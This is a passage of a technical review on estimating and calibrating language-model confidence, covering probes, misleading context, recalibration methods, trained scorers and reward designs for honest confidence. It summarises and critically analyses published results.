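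A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a model's answer is right from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. It needs answers already marked right or wrong, and access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial services do not have. When Simhi and colleagues trained a probe on a mixture with extra high-certainty errors, it outperformed the general-purpose methods by 1% to 5%.

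Zhou and colleagues trained probes too. One version used the activations at the last token of the answer, and another averaged the activations over several tokens, such as those with the highest or lowest uncertainty. They compared both with three scores that need no training: the average log probability of the tokens, the probability the model gives to "true" when asked to judge its answer, and a combined uncertainty score based on logits. The table gives AUROC, with the best of the three untrained scores in each row.

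| Model | Questions | Best untrained score | Probe on last token | Probe on averaged tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar 1 9B | TruthfulQA | 0.597 | 0.706 | 0.734 |
| Fanar 1 9B | TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.739 | 0.765 |
| Fanar 1 9B | Mathematics | 0.757 | 0.790 | 0.833 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthfulQA | 0.642 | 0.794 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.812 | 0.786 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 0.664 | 0.703 | 0.699 |
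| Gemma 3 12B | TruthfulQA | 0.598 | 0.728 | 0.733 |
| Gemma 3 12B | TriviaQA | 0.806 | 0.810 | 0.818 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Mathematics | 0.791 | 0.834 | 0.786 |

The averaged probe gains 0.12 to 0.14 on TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to elicit common misconceptions. On TriviaQA it gains about 0.01 for two models and loses about 0.01 for the third. Choosing tokens by their uncertainty is the paper's main technical idea, but it adds little, since both probes average 0.768 over the nine rows. The averaged probe also had an advantage, because Zhou and colleagues tried several sets of tokens and reported the best.

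None of these scores comes from the misleading passages, which is a larger gap in the evidence. The passages were written for HotpotQA and Natural Questions, and the table covers other question sets. The experiment shows that uncertainty fails to flag errors caused by misleading text, and that probes often detect other errors better than uncertainty does. It does not show whether probes would also catch the errors caused by misleading text.

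*HACK* comes closer to testing this. A probe trained on errors from one kind of prompt detected errors from another kind almost as well, with a difference of less than 5%. By contrast, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that even a model's internal activations often lack the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones, because probes perform poorly on unfamiliar material. The two positions are compatible. *HACK* tested its probes across prompts but kept the same model and type of question, and every error was on a question that the model could answer. In such cases, the activations contain more information that a probe can use than when the model never learned the fact.

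### When the right answer is also in the context

Context can contain the right answer along with wrong ones. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) asked nine models factual questions, first without answer options and then with four, one of them correct. The models reported their confidence from 0 to 100. With the options, accuracy rose in every case and calibration error usually fell.

| Model and questions | Right, open question | Right, four options | ECE, open question | ECE, four options |
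|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, SimpleQA | 8.5% | 47.4% | 0.750 | 0.320 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 35.1% | 73.4% | 0.450 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | 89.7% | 95.6% | 0.071 | 0.083 |
| GPT-4-turbo, TriviaQA | 90.4% | 95.4% | 0.025 | 0.048 |

Chhikara took the idea from psychology, where considering alternatives makes people less overconfident. The figures suggest a simpler explanation for the lower ECE, which is that accuracy rose while confidence barely changed. If a model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE, and for both models on SimpleQA that sum is about 0.8 with or without the options. Accuracy rose because the prompt now included the right answer and guaranteed that it was among the options. Random guessing alone would score 25%. Users who could supply such a list would need the model much less.

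On TriviaQA, where GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo were already accurate, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose. Chhikara attributes this to inflated confidence, but that cannot fully explain GPT-4o's ECE of 0.083. Since 95.55% of its answers were correct and confidence cannot exceed 1, overconfidence can contribute at most 0.045. At least 0.038 must therefore come from confidence that was too low.

The options also did some harm. They turned 1,569 of GPT-4o's wrong answers on SimpleQA into right ones, but also turned 137 right answers into wrong ones. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the figures were 119 and 57, so about a third of the changes were for the worse. Models also almost stopped abstaining when given options. Gemma 2 9B left 33% of SimpleQA questions unanswered without options, but under 2% with them.

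Adding a correct passage protects less well against a false passage than against a true but inapplicable one. When Wang and colleagues added the correct passage to the misleading one, errors from inapplicable passages dropped to 0.9%, but false passages still misled the models in 21.0% of cases. That rate was 38.1% when the false passage came first and 3.9% when the correct one did. Instructing the models to use only applicable passages and otherwise abstain roughly halved the errors from inapplicable passages, but mostly because the models abstained, and it reduced accuracy even when the correct passage was present.

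Irrelevant documents can also make the right one harder to find. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six leading commercial models on 41 questions about invented financial documents. The models searched a folder containing either only the relevant files or those files among many others, and each answered every question three times. Accuracy was lower for all six models when the folder held the extra files. For example, it fell from 82.9% to 78.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, from 89.4% to 77.9% for Anthropic's Fable 5, and from 85.2% to 67.5% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to Sánchez, the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong.

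Running out of searches was a clearer sign of a wrong answer than the model's stated confidence. With the full folder, Fable 5 used up its search allowance in 55% of runs and had to answer anyway. It was right in 72% of those runs and in 87% of the others. The study is small and comes from a company, Toryx. An audit of the study's automatic grader found that several conclusions depended on how the grader worked. A model may also fail in this test because it never finds the relevant file, which is a different problem from finding it and being misled.

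### Adding text round after round

In *Shadows in the Attention*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether errors build up over long conversations. They added snippets of text to TruthfulQA questions over 15 rounds and tested six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One series of snippets was relevant but contained a few subtle mistakes, and the other was irrelevant or distracting. Wei and colleagues report that hallucinations increased and then levelled off, and that after five to seven rounds the models' attention (the weight they give to each earlier token) "locked" and errors became hard to correct.

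The data do not support much of this. Error rates were already between 78% and 96% after one round, so they had little room to rise. The detector flagged an answer if it failed any one of three tests. One test looked for names or numbers absent from the reference answers, so a true answer with an extra name or number counted as a hallucination. From round 7 onwards, all six models had exactly the same average similarity to the reference answers, 0.8228 with relevant snippets and 0.8119 with irrelevant ones. Different models should not produce identical averages. One possible cause is that the scoring program read the accumulated snippets along with the answers.

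The "locking" also has a more ordinary explanation. Wei and colleagues compared attention before and after adding text, using a measure whose maximum is ln 2 (about 0.693), and found that it settled near 0.69 in every model. To compare texts of different lengths, they padded the shorter text's attention values with numbers close to zero. As the added text grows, more of the attention falls on positions where the original had almost none, which pushes the measure towards its maximum whether or not the model has become harder to correct.

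The paper describes some of the errors as "high-confidence" based on changes in internal activations, but it did not measure confidence in the answers. It remains an open question whether confidence rises as misleading text accumulates over a conversation.

### What a confidence threshold lets through

A threshold works best on errors that come from missing knowledge. In Zhou and colleagues' tests without misleading passages, average log probability alone had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.81 on TriviaQA, so wrong answers tended to have lower probabilities than correct ones. On TruthfulQA, its AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.60. A model can give a widespread misconception as high a probability as a fact, even when nothing in the context is misleading.

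Stated confidence can also reflect how famous a subject is more than whether the model knows the answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared models' confidence with the fame of a question's subject and with whether the model had known the fact beforehand. Claude's confidence had a correlation of about 0.39 with each. For GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.31 with fame and 0.21 with knowledge. Filtering GPT-4o's answers by a confidence threshold would therefore tend to keep answers about famous subjects, including wrong ones.

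Suppose a model can answer 900 of 1,000 questions and gets the other 100 wrong through ignorance. A confidence threshold stops 80 of those errors and lets 20 through. Now a new prompt makes the model get 10% of the 900 known answers wrong, and 40% of these 90 errors are above the threshold, a share towards the upper end of what Simhi and colleagues found. Another 36 errors get through, so 56 errors reach the user instead of 20, although the same threshold still stops most errors of both kinds.

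A misleading document could do far more damage than a change of wording, judging by the 75.4% that Wang and colleagues measured for false passages. It is harder to say how many of those errors a threshold would stop. The experiments that measured confidence most carefully used models with at most 27 billion parameters, and one of them, by Zhou and colleagues, used passages that another model wrote specifically to mislead. There is good evidence that context changes the answers of the leading models of 2026, but much less evidence about how it affects their confidence. Comparing a model's answers with and without the document is another way to detect when the document has changed an answer, but it helps little when the model needs the document to answer at all.

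## Recalibrating scores and training models to report confidence

Developers can improve a confidence score either by correcting it after the model has answered or by training a model to produce a better one. Both methods need answers already marked right or wrong, and the result depends on how closely those answers resemble the ones the system will give in use. A misleading document or an unfamiliar prompt can easily put the system in conditions that the marked answers don't cover.

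### Four corrections applied after the answer

Temperature scaling, Platt scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression all turn a raw score into a corrected one without changing the model or its answers. The first two work on the logit of the score, which for a confidence c is

z = ln(c / (1 − c))

The logit is 0 at a confidence of 0.5 and about 2.2 at 0.9. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts a logit back into a confidence.

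Temperature scaling divides every logit z by the same number T, so the confidence becomes σ(z/T). If T is above 1, confidence moves towards 0.5. With T = 2, for example, 0.9 becomes 0.75. On a multiple-choice question, it divides each option's logit by T before converting them all to probabilities, as *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes. The most likely option stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

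Platt scaling adds a second adjustable number:

q = σ(az + b)

Platt scaling finds a and b by logistic regression on the marked answers. For a single score, temperature scaling is the special case where a = 1/T and b = 0. In the earlier ten-answer example, three of the five answers at 0.9 were right, as were two of the five at 0.5. The best temperature is about 5.4, which turns 0.9 into 0.6. Temperature scaling always leaves 0.5 unchanged because its logit is 0, so the lower group stays overconfident and the ECE is 0.05. Platt scaling with a = 0.37 and b = −0.41 gives 0.6 and 0.4, which match the accuracy of both groups.

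Histogram binning sorts the marked answers into bins with preset boundaries and replaces every score in a bin with the bin's accuracy. Isotonic regression instead learns the boundaries from the data, and never lets the corrected score fall as the raw score rises. Suppose that answers at 0.7 are right 80% of the time and an equal number of answers at 0.8 are right 60% of the time. Histogram binning with a separate bin for each score would return 0.8 and 0.6, which reverses their order. Isotonic regression would pool them and return 0.7 for both. Both methods can therefore change AUROC, whereas Platt scaling cannot when a is positive.

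*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compares such methods on image and document classifiers. Temperature scaling worked very well on most datasets, despite fitting only one number. The paper also suggests why the networks were overconfident. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more certain, so its confidence outgrows its accuracy on new examples. Every correction tested assumes that the marked examples and future ones come from the same distribution.

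Recalibration methods that have more to learn need more marked answers. According to *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), Platt scaling needs a number of answers proportional to 1/ε² to get within an error of about ε, and histogram binning with B bins needs roughly B times as many. With either method, halving the error takes four times as many answers.

Those are rates of growth, but sampling arithmetic gives a rough count of the answers needed. If a bin's true accuracy is 70%, an estimate from n answers has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / n). Reducing that to 0.05 takes 84 answers, so ten equally filled bins need 840. Platt scaling uses every answer to fit two parameters, so a few hundred answers may be enough, and temperature scaling should need no more than that. Isotonic regression has no fixed requirement because the data determine its groups. Where scores are sparse, a group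 may hold only a few answers, and its measured accuracy may be mostly luck.

### Why one correction can fail for some questions

*Local Calibration* (2021) classifies all four methods as global because each applies a single transformation to every answer. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) explains the problem using the example of a model that answers questions about US state capitals and also supplies academic citations for theorems. Suppose the model reports a confidence of 0.8 for every answer, and gets 95% of the capitals and 45% of the citations right. With equal numbers of each, a global correction changes 0.8 to 0.7, the average accuracy. The ECE is then 0, but the score is 0.25 too low for capitals and 0.25 too high for citations.

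Fitting a separate correction for each kind of question would solve this if every question belonged to exactly one kind. A question can be about mathematics, be at school level and come with a document all at once, and separate corrections for those three groups may disagree. Multicalibration is a method for overlapping groups. It requires the score to match accuracy within every group at every level of confidence. The basic algorithm has four steps:

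1. Round all scores to a grid, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on.
2. For each combination of a group and a score, find the average gap between the score and the outcomes.
3. Pick the combination with the largest squared gap, weighted by its share of the answers, and add the gap to every score in it.
4. Repeat until the remaining error in every group is below a chosen limit α.

The algorithm always stops in fewer than 4/α² rounds. However, if a combination contains very few marked answers, the correction fits noise. Detommaso and colleagues reduced this overfitting by correcting all scores above or below a value together, rescaling them instead of adding a constant, and stopping once the error on a separate set of answers no longer fell. They formed groups by clustering similar prompts or by asking the language model yes-or-no questions, such as whether a prompt is ambiguous.

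They tested the methods on six question sets with four open models from 2022 and 2023. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the raw scores had an average Brier score of 0.305. Linear scaling, a global method close to Platt scaling, reduced it to 0.228, and the improved multicalibration algorithm to 0.225. The basic algorithm did worse than linear scaling on all six sets.

Multicalibration should help most within topics, and it beat linear scaling on all 16 MMLU topics, but only by a little. On average, the squared calibration error fell from 0.091 to 0.027 with linear scaling and to 0.023 with multicalibration. The differences were largest in a few subjects such as security, where the error fell from 0.149 to 0.038 with linear scaling and to 0.024 with multicalibration. On this evidence, it makes sense to try linear scaling first because it is simpler.

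Exam topics may be a mild test, though, because accuracy can differ much more between clean prompts and prompts with misleading documents than between topics. Questions that come with a misleading document could in principle form one of the groups, but the system would have to recognise the group when a user asks the question, and nobody labels documents as misleading in advance. It could instead use a group such as "the answer changes when the document is removed". Rare groups also require marking many answers. If 2% of questions come with a misleading document, collecting 84 such cases means marking about 4,200 answers, and that fills only one bin. Detommaso and colleagues warn that their guarantees cover prompts distributed like the marked ones and do not extend to prompts written to deceive.

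In *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs*, Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024) applied multicalibration to ten confidence scores, using clusters of similar questions and answers as groups. No score was best on every dataset, so they combined the recalibrated scores by logistic regression. On TriviaQA, the combination had a Brier score of 0.111, compared with 0.143 for the best single score, which was based on agreement among samples. This gain is far larger than the one from grouping by topic, because adding another kind of score provides information that rescaling a single score cannot.

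### Training a second model to score the answers

Another option is to train a separate, smaller model to read a question and an answer and estimate the chance that the answer is right. *Influences on LLM Calibration* (Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2025) used BERT, a language model from 2018, in two versions that don't need token probabilities. Calib-1 reads a single language model's answer. Calib-n reads the answers of five or seven models to the same question, so it can learn that disagreement between them is a sign that an answer may be wrong.

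For three of their four question sets, they trained on 2,000 answers and tested on 1,000. For the fourth, WikiQA, they trained on 1,040 and tested on 293. Another language model marked the answers. They covered 12 open models and four prompt styles: a bare question, a request for confidence, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and a prompt with worked examples. They also varied the training loss. Focal loss, which gives more weight to answers where the prediction is badly off, performed best in more comparisons than the standard logarithmic loss.

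The table gives results for Gemma 2 27B on Natural Questions, with focal loss for the trained versions.

| Confidence score | ECE, asked for confidence | Brier, asked for confidence | ECE, worked examples | Brier, worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.445 | 0.417 | 0.235 | 0.308 |
| Token probability, Platt scaling | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.133 | 0.264 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.512 | 0.471 | – | – |
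| Calib-1 | 0.038 | 0.215 | 0.123 | 0.227 |
| Calib-n | 0.083 | 0.217 | 0.085 | 0.220 |

Calib-1 had less than half the calibration error of Calib-n under one prompt but nearly one and a half times as much under the other. Xia and colleagues found no method that performed best across all models, datasets and prompts. Across all the combinations, Calib-1 with focal loss had the most wins and verbalised confidence had the fewest.

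The comparison probably overstates the trained models' advantage. Setting a to 0 in Platt scaling gives every answer the same confidence score, and if that score equals the model's accuracy, the Brier score is at most 0.25. Platt scaling's Brier score of 0.293 on new questions therefore suggests that it was fitted poorly, or on answers whose accuracy differed from that of the test set. In settings where the language model was right more than 70% of the time, Platt-scaled token probability had the lowest calibration error of all the methods.

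The four prompt styles are also broad categories. Xia and colleagues leave smaller wording changes to later work, but a harmless rewording was enough to cause confident errors in experiments by Simhi and colleagues. BERT receives only the question and the answer, so it cannot learn that a particular document caused the mistake.

### Comparing answers with and without the document

A score can use the context in two ways. The simpler is to ask the model a narrower question. When Valentin and colleagues asked Mistral 7B whether a claim contradicted its source text, the Brier score (lower is better) was 0.063 on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, compared with 0.073 when they asked whether the claim was correct. On a set of summaries, asking about correctness was slightly better, at 0.198 against 0.201.

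The other way is to take the document away and see what happens to the answers. Yuan, Zhang and Kao (2025), in *A Context-Aware Dual-Metric Framework for Confidence Estimation in Large Language Models*, built a method called CRUX on this idea. It samples n answers to a question with the passage and n without it, then groups each set by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. The spread of a set is its entropy,

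H = −Σ P(k) ln P(k)

where P(k) is the share of the answers in group k. Entropy is 0 when all the answers agree and ln n when all n differ.

CRUX's first measure, the entropy reduction, is the entropy without the passage minus the entropy with it. A large positive value means that the model had been guessing and the passage settled the question. A value near 0 is ambiguous, because the model may have already known the answer or may have remained uncertain even with the passage. To separate those cases, CRUX adds a second measure, global consistency, which pools all 2n answers and takes the negative of the average distance in meaning between pairs, so a higher value means more consistent answers. A variant uses the distance from a central answer instead. A small two-layer neural network, trained on marked answers, combines both measures into a confidence between 0 and 1.

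The next table compares the two measures in five simplified cases. Each case uses ten answers of each kind, with a distance of 1 between any two answers that differ in meaning. The cases are illustrations, not results from the paper.

| Case | Entropy reduction | Global consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the answer, passage agrees | 0 | 0 |
| Model knows the answer, false passage changes all ten | 0 | −0.53 |
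| Model doesn't know, true passage settles it | 2.30 | −0.76 |
| Model doesn't know, false passage settles it | 2.30 | −0.76 |
| All 20 answers differ | 0 | −1 |

When a false passage changes an answer the model would otherwise get right, the answers sampled with the passage disagree with those sampled without it. Sampling only with the passage would miss this, since all ten of those answers agree. But when the model can't answer without the passage, true and false passages produce the same pattern of answers, and CRUX would give both the same confidence. Many systems supply documents precisely because the model can't answer without them.

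Yuan and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen on three reading-comprehension sets (CoQA, SQuAD and QuAC), a biomedical set (BioASQ) and an educational one (EduQG). They kept only the reading-comprehension questions that the passage could answer, and they did not test false passages. The six baselines were two measures of word overlap between answers, three measures that treat the answers as a network linked by similarity, and a count of distinct meanings. The table gives AUROC.

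| Dataset | Llama, best baseline | Llama, CRUX | Qwen, best baseline | Qwen, CRUX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.867 | 0.892 | 0.763 | 0.785 |
| SQuAD | 0.914 | 0.917 | 0.744 | 0.779 |
| QuAC | 0.910 | 0.910 | 0.744 | 0.753 |
| BioASQ | 0.901 | 0.936 | 0.677 | 0.794 |
| EduQG | 0.943 | 0.957 | 0.879 | 0.906 |

CRUX came first in all ten comparisons, though on QuAC with Llama its lead was only 0.0004. The average gain was 0.029, and one result, Qwen on BioASQ, accounts for about 40% of the total gain. CRUX also had the advantage of a network trained on marked answers, whereas the baselines are fixed formulas, and it drew ten extra answers without the passage.

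Yuan and colleagues also ran CRUX without global consistency, leaving only the entropy reduction. That version did worse than the best baseline in eight of the ten comparisons. With Llama on EduQG, its AUROC was 0.763, compared with 0.943. The entropy reduction, which was designed to show whether the model used its context, is therefore weak by itself. Without a matching test of global consistency alone, it is hard to tell how much the entropy reduction adds.

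Grouping answers by meaning also sometimes worsened results. For Qwen on CoQA, AUROC was 0.803 without grouping and 0.785 with it. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to similar wrong answers the model gave without the passage, such as several versions of a claim that cotton isn't a colour. Grouping these answers makes the model look more certain than it was, so the passage seems to have contributed less.

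A language-inference model compared each sampled answer with the reference answer, and a question counted as correct if most of its sampled answers were marked correct. The AUROC figures therefore measure how well CRUX predicts whether the model is usually right on a question, which is slightly different from whether the one answer a user sees is right.

Yuan and colleagues assume that the passage is supplied and informative. They leave systems that search for their own documents to future work, and suggest that such systems should also score the relevance and reliability of what they find. In the illustrative cases above, a true and a false passage produce the same pattern of answers, so only evidence about the passage itself can distinguish them.

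### Rewards for honest confidence

Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding some of its outputs more than others. In the usual setup for mathematics, a program rewards only right answers, so the model gains nothing by admitting doubt. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the reward for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and trained it on about 17,000 mathematics problems.

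Wu and colleagues first tried the instruction from Kalai and colleagues, which states a confidence target t and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for errors. Each training problem came with a random target between 0 and 1. The model learned to abstain more, but it abstained about equally often at every target, even at 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty. Wu and colleagues attribute this to noisy training. The size of the penalty may be part of the reason, since it rises from 1 point at a target of 0.5 to 99 points at 0.99.

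In the version that worked, the model writes a confidence p next to its answer, and the software withholds the answer if p is below the user's target. Wu and colleagues rescaled the rewards to lie between −1 and 1 and averaged them over all targets, which gives

reward = 2p − p² for a right answer, and −p² for a wrong one

The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that number and the reported confidence. The squared difference is the Brier score, so the best confidence to report is the true chance of being right. If that chance is 30%, reporting 0.3 earns 0.51 when the answer is right and −0.09 when it is wrong, an average of 0.09. Reporting 0.9 earns 0.99 or −0.81, an average of −0.27. Over many problems, training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of report that earned higher rewards.

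The reward needs the correctness part because a Brier score alone does not reward right answers. With both parts, a calibrated model that is right with probability p receives an average reward of p², so it still gains from being right more often, but much less on hard problems than on easy ones. Raising accuracy from 10% to 20% adds 0.03, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. A reward for correctness alone would add 0.10 in both cases.

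Wu and colleagues also tried a version that doesn't require the model to write down its confidence. PPO, a common training method, uses a second network called a critic to predict the reward. When the reward is correctness, the critic's prediction at the end of an answer estimates the chance that the answer is right.

The main test was BeyondAIME, a set of 100 competition problems. The last column gives the Brier score of a constant confidence, which is the threshold for the base-rate test from the first section.

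| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | Base-rate Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29.1% | 0.715 | 0.599 | 0.206 |
| Trained on correctness only | 36.1% | 0.786 | 0.518 | 0.231 |
| Trained to write its confidence | 39.5% | 0.902 | 0.161 | 0.239 |
| Critic's prediction | 38.7% | 0.881 | 0.141 | 0.237 |
| o4-mini | 52.7% | 0.738 | 0.241 | 0.249 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.706 | 0.208 | 0.218 |

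Training took the model's confidence scores from far worse than a constant score for every answer to clearly better than one, without reducing its accuracy. The scores from GPT-5 and o4-mini were only slightly better than the constant.

The paper's headline comparison needs careful reading because it measures growth in the ratio of right to wrong answers shown to the user. The ratio is averaged over all confidence targets and compared with the ratio when the model answers everything. It grew by a factor of about 2.2 for one version of the small model and 1.2 for GPT-5 (0.806 and 0.207 on a logarithmic scale). But GPT-5 started with 2.1 right answers for every wrong one, and the small model with 0.63. After abstention the ratios were about 2.6 and 1.4, so GPT-5 users still saw a higher proportion of right answers.

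The same approach can score single steps of a solution even though the program marks only the final answer. The model writes a confidence for each step, and the reward uses either the product or the minimum of those values. With the product, the model can give a wrong solution a suitably low score while every step still looks fairly safe, since ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%. With the minimum, it has to give at least one step a low score. When GPT-5 marked the steps, AUROC was 0.788 for the minimum, 0.741 for the product and 0.617 before training.

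Wu and colleagues then tested the mathematics-trained model on SimpleQA's factual questions, without further training, and describe the result as a "meta-skill" that transfers. The ordering of the scores improved, with AUROC rising from 0.561 to 0.704. Calibration also improved but remained poor. The model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, while its calibration error of 0.459 implies an average confidence of around 50%. Its Brier score was 0.341, whereas reporting 5.8% confidence on every question would have scored 0.055. They note that the calibration error is close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.451, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was badly overconfident on this test.

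Rewarding only correctness may make a model's confidence less reliable, depending on how confidence is measured. In the table, this reward raised the AUROC of written confidence from 0.715 to 0.786. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, instead measured token probabilities and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. As their Qwen2.5-Math models became more accurate, the probabilities became worse at distinguishing right solutions from wrong ones. They attribute this to the usual reward, which raises the probability of every right solution regardless of how the wrong ones rank and so tends to sharpen the model's output distribution as a whole. They changed the training to update the model most strongly where a wrong solution has a higher probability than a right one. This improved AUROC by up to 15%, while accuracy stayed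 similar or rose slightly.

### What trained models learn about their own errors

A model trained to report its confidence might learn to recognise its errors, or it might learn a shortcut. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, designed an experiment to distinguish the two. They tested ten open models on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic, and recorded the probability each model gave to the correct option, which they call its accuracy on that question. They then trained an adapted copy of each model, with a small probe on its final activations, to predict this accuracy before answering.

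They compared the predictions with a second quantity, output consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's answers are:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

Here H is the entropy of the probabilities over the M options. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is right, but its accuracy on the question is 97% if that option is right and 1% if it is wrong. A score that follows consistency therefore cannot reveal the error.

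Training improved the predictions. On new topics, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.73 for trained models, compared with 0.04 for the confidence that untrained models wrote out. Part of that difference could come from using a probe instead of written numbers.

When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on some medical topics and tested on others, its confidence correlated more strongly with the consistency of its answers (0.94) than with their accuracy (0.81). It gave high confidence to its answers on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for random guessing, even though its real accuracy on many questions was close to zero. In arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

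Yax and colleagues attribute the contrast to distance from the training data. The arithmetic test used multiplication by a one-digit number, and training had included harder multiplications as well as additions and subtractions of the same size. The medical and scientific tests covered subjects absent from training. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on medical or science questions, their confidence also followed consistency. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from its nearest training questions, the more closely confidence matched consistency rather than accuracy. The models also learned to follow consistency early in training and accuracy later.

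A model can learn from examples marked right or wrong that it tends to fail at a certain kind of question, much as an outside observer could. On unfamiliar kinds of question, it has no such examples and can only use how strongly it favours its answer. If it learned a falsehood in training as firmly as a fact, that signal may not distinguish the two.

The same weakness affects sampling agreement, which measures consistency directly. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 100 TriviaQA questions and drew three extra answers to each. All three extra answers agreed with the original answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. These results show that sampling agreement can miss a large share of a model's mistakes. Agreement had AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790 for the two models, compared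 with 0.956 and 0.937 for verbalised confidence. However, seventeen errors are too few to settle which score is better, particularly since Matta and colleagues found the opposite ranking with 16 samples.

Yax and colleagues did not change the context of their questions, and their models were small and answered without reasoning first. Even so, the result fits two findings from tests with different setups. The probes in *HACK* worked almost as well on errors from a new prompt as on the errors they were trained on, though the questions were of the same type. The model that Wu and colleagues trained on mathematics was well calibrated in that subject but badly overconfident on general facts.

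This suggests that the marked examples should include answers given with misleading documents attached. If a model were trained only on clean prompts, its confidence when given a misleading document would probably depend on how consistent its answers were. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, false passages tended to make answers wrong on every run. Such consistent answers would get high confidence even though they were wrong.

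## Fixed prompts that ask for confidence or reward "I don't know"

Customers of a commercial model usually can't retrain it, but they can put the same instructions in front of every question. Those instructions may ask for a confidence score, offer points for "I don't know", or do both.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested prompts that ask for confidence on models tuned with human feedback, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude. The models' written confidence was usually better calibrated than the probabilities they gave to their answers. For GPT-4 on TriviaQA, the ECE was 0.024 for written confidence and 0.078 for the probabilities. Many of the models didn't reveal token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated them from the agreement among ten sampled answers. Claude 1 was an exception, with worse calibration for written confidence on two of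 the three question sets. Asking GPT-4 for four guesses, each with a probability, cut its ECE on science questions from 0.201 to 0.056, but it did not make low confidence a better guide to which answers to drop. *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (2024) tested a prompt that has the model list relevant facts and reflect on them before answering. This produced fewer very high confidence scores than ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but written confidence was still too high.

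### The three parts of I-CALM

Zong and colleagues built I-CALM to make a model withhold its doubtful answers. The prompt asks for a confidence between 0 and 1, to four decimal places. It also states payoffs, which in the main version are 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". Finally, it lists five principles: tell the truth, treat all topics with respect and humility, make no assumptions without evidence, take responsibility for your words, and honour reason and clarity.

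A model can always lower its false-answer rate by abstaining more, so the test has to check whether it abstains on the right questions. Whenever the model says "I don't know", it must also give its best guess. A user would not see the guess, but the researchers can mark it and find out what the abstention prevented. The paper calls this a second stage, although the prompt asks for the guess in the same response. The quality of the abstentions is then

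J = share of wrong answers withheld + share of right answers given − 1

A model that abstains at random gets a J of about 0, and one that withholds all its wrong answers and none of its right ones gets 1. In the main test, GPT-5 mini answered questions from PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects. For every 1,000 questions, its answer or best guess was wrong on about 550 and right on about 450. With I-CALM, it withheld 350 of the wrong answers (63.6%) and gave 364 of the right ones (80.8%), so J was 0.44. The user would get 564 answers, 200 of them wrong.

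The most useful comparison for I-CALM is with a much simpler method that asks the model for an answer and its confidence, without payoffs or principles. Software then keeps the most confident answers until coverage matches I-CALM's.

| Model and method | Coverage | False-answer rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, plain question | 0.970 | 0.533 | 0.044 |
| GPT-5 mini, confidence threshold | 0.564 | 0.323 | 0.482 |
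| GPT-5 mini, I-CALM | 0.564 | 0.355 | 0.444 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, plain question | 0.999 | 0.444 | 0.000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, confidence threshold | 0.706 | 0.330 | 0.328 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, I-CALM | 0.706 | 0.322 | 0.380 |
| Llama 3 8B, plain question | 0.963 | 0.683 | 0.048 |
| Llama 3 8B, confidence threshold | 0.447 | 0.571 | 0.275 |
| Llama 3 8B, I-CALM | 0.447 | 0.515 | 0.490 |

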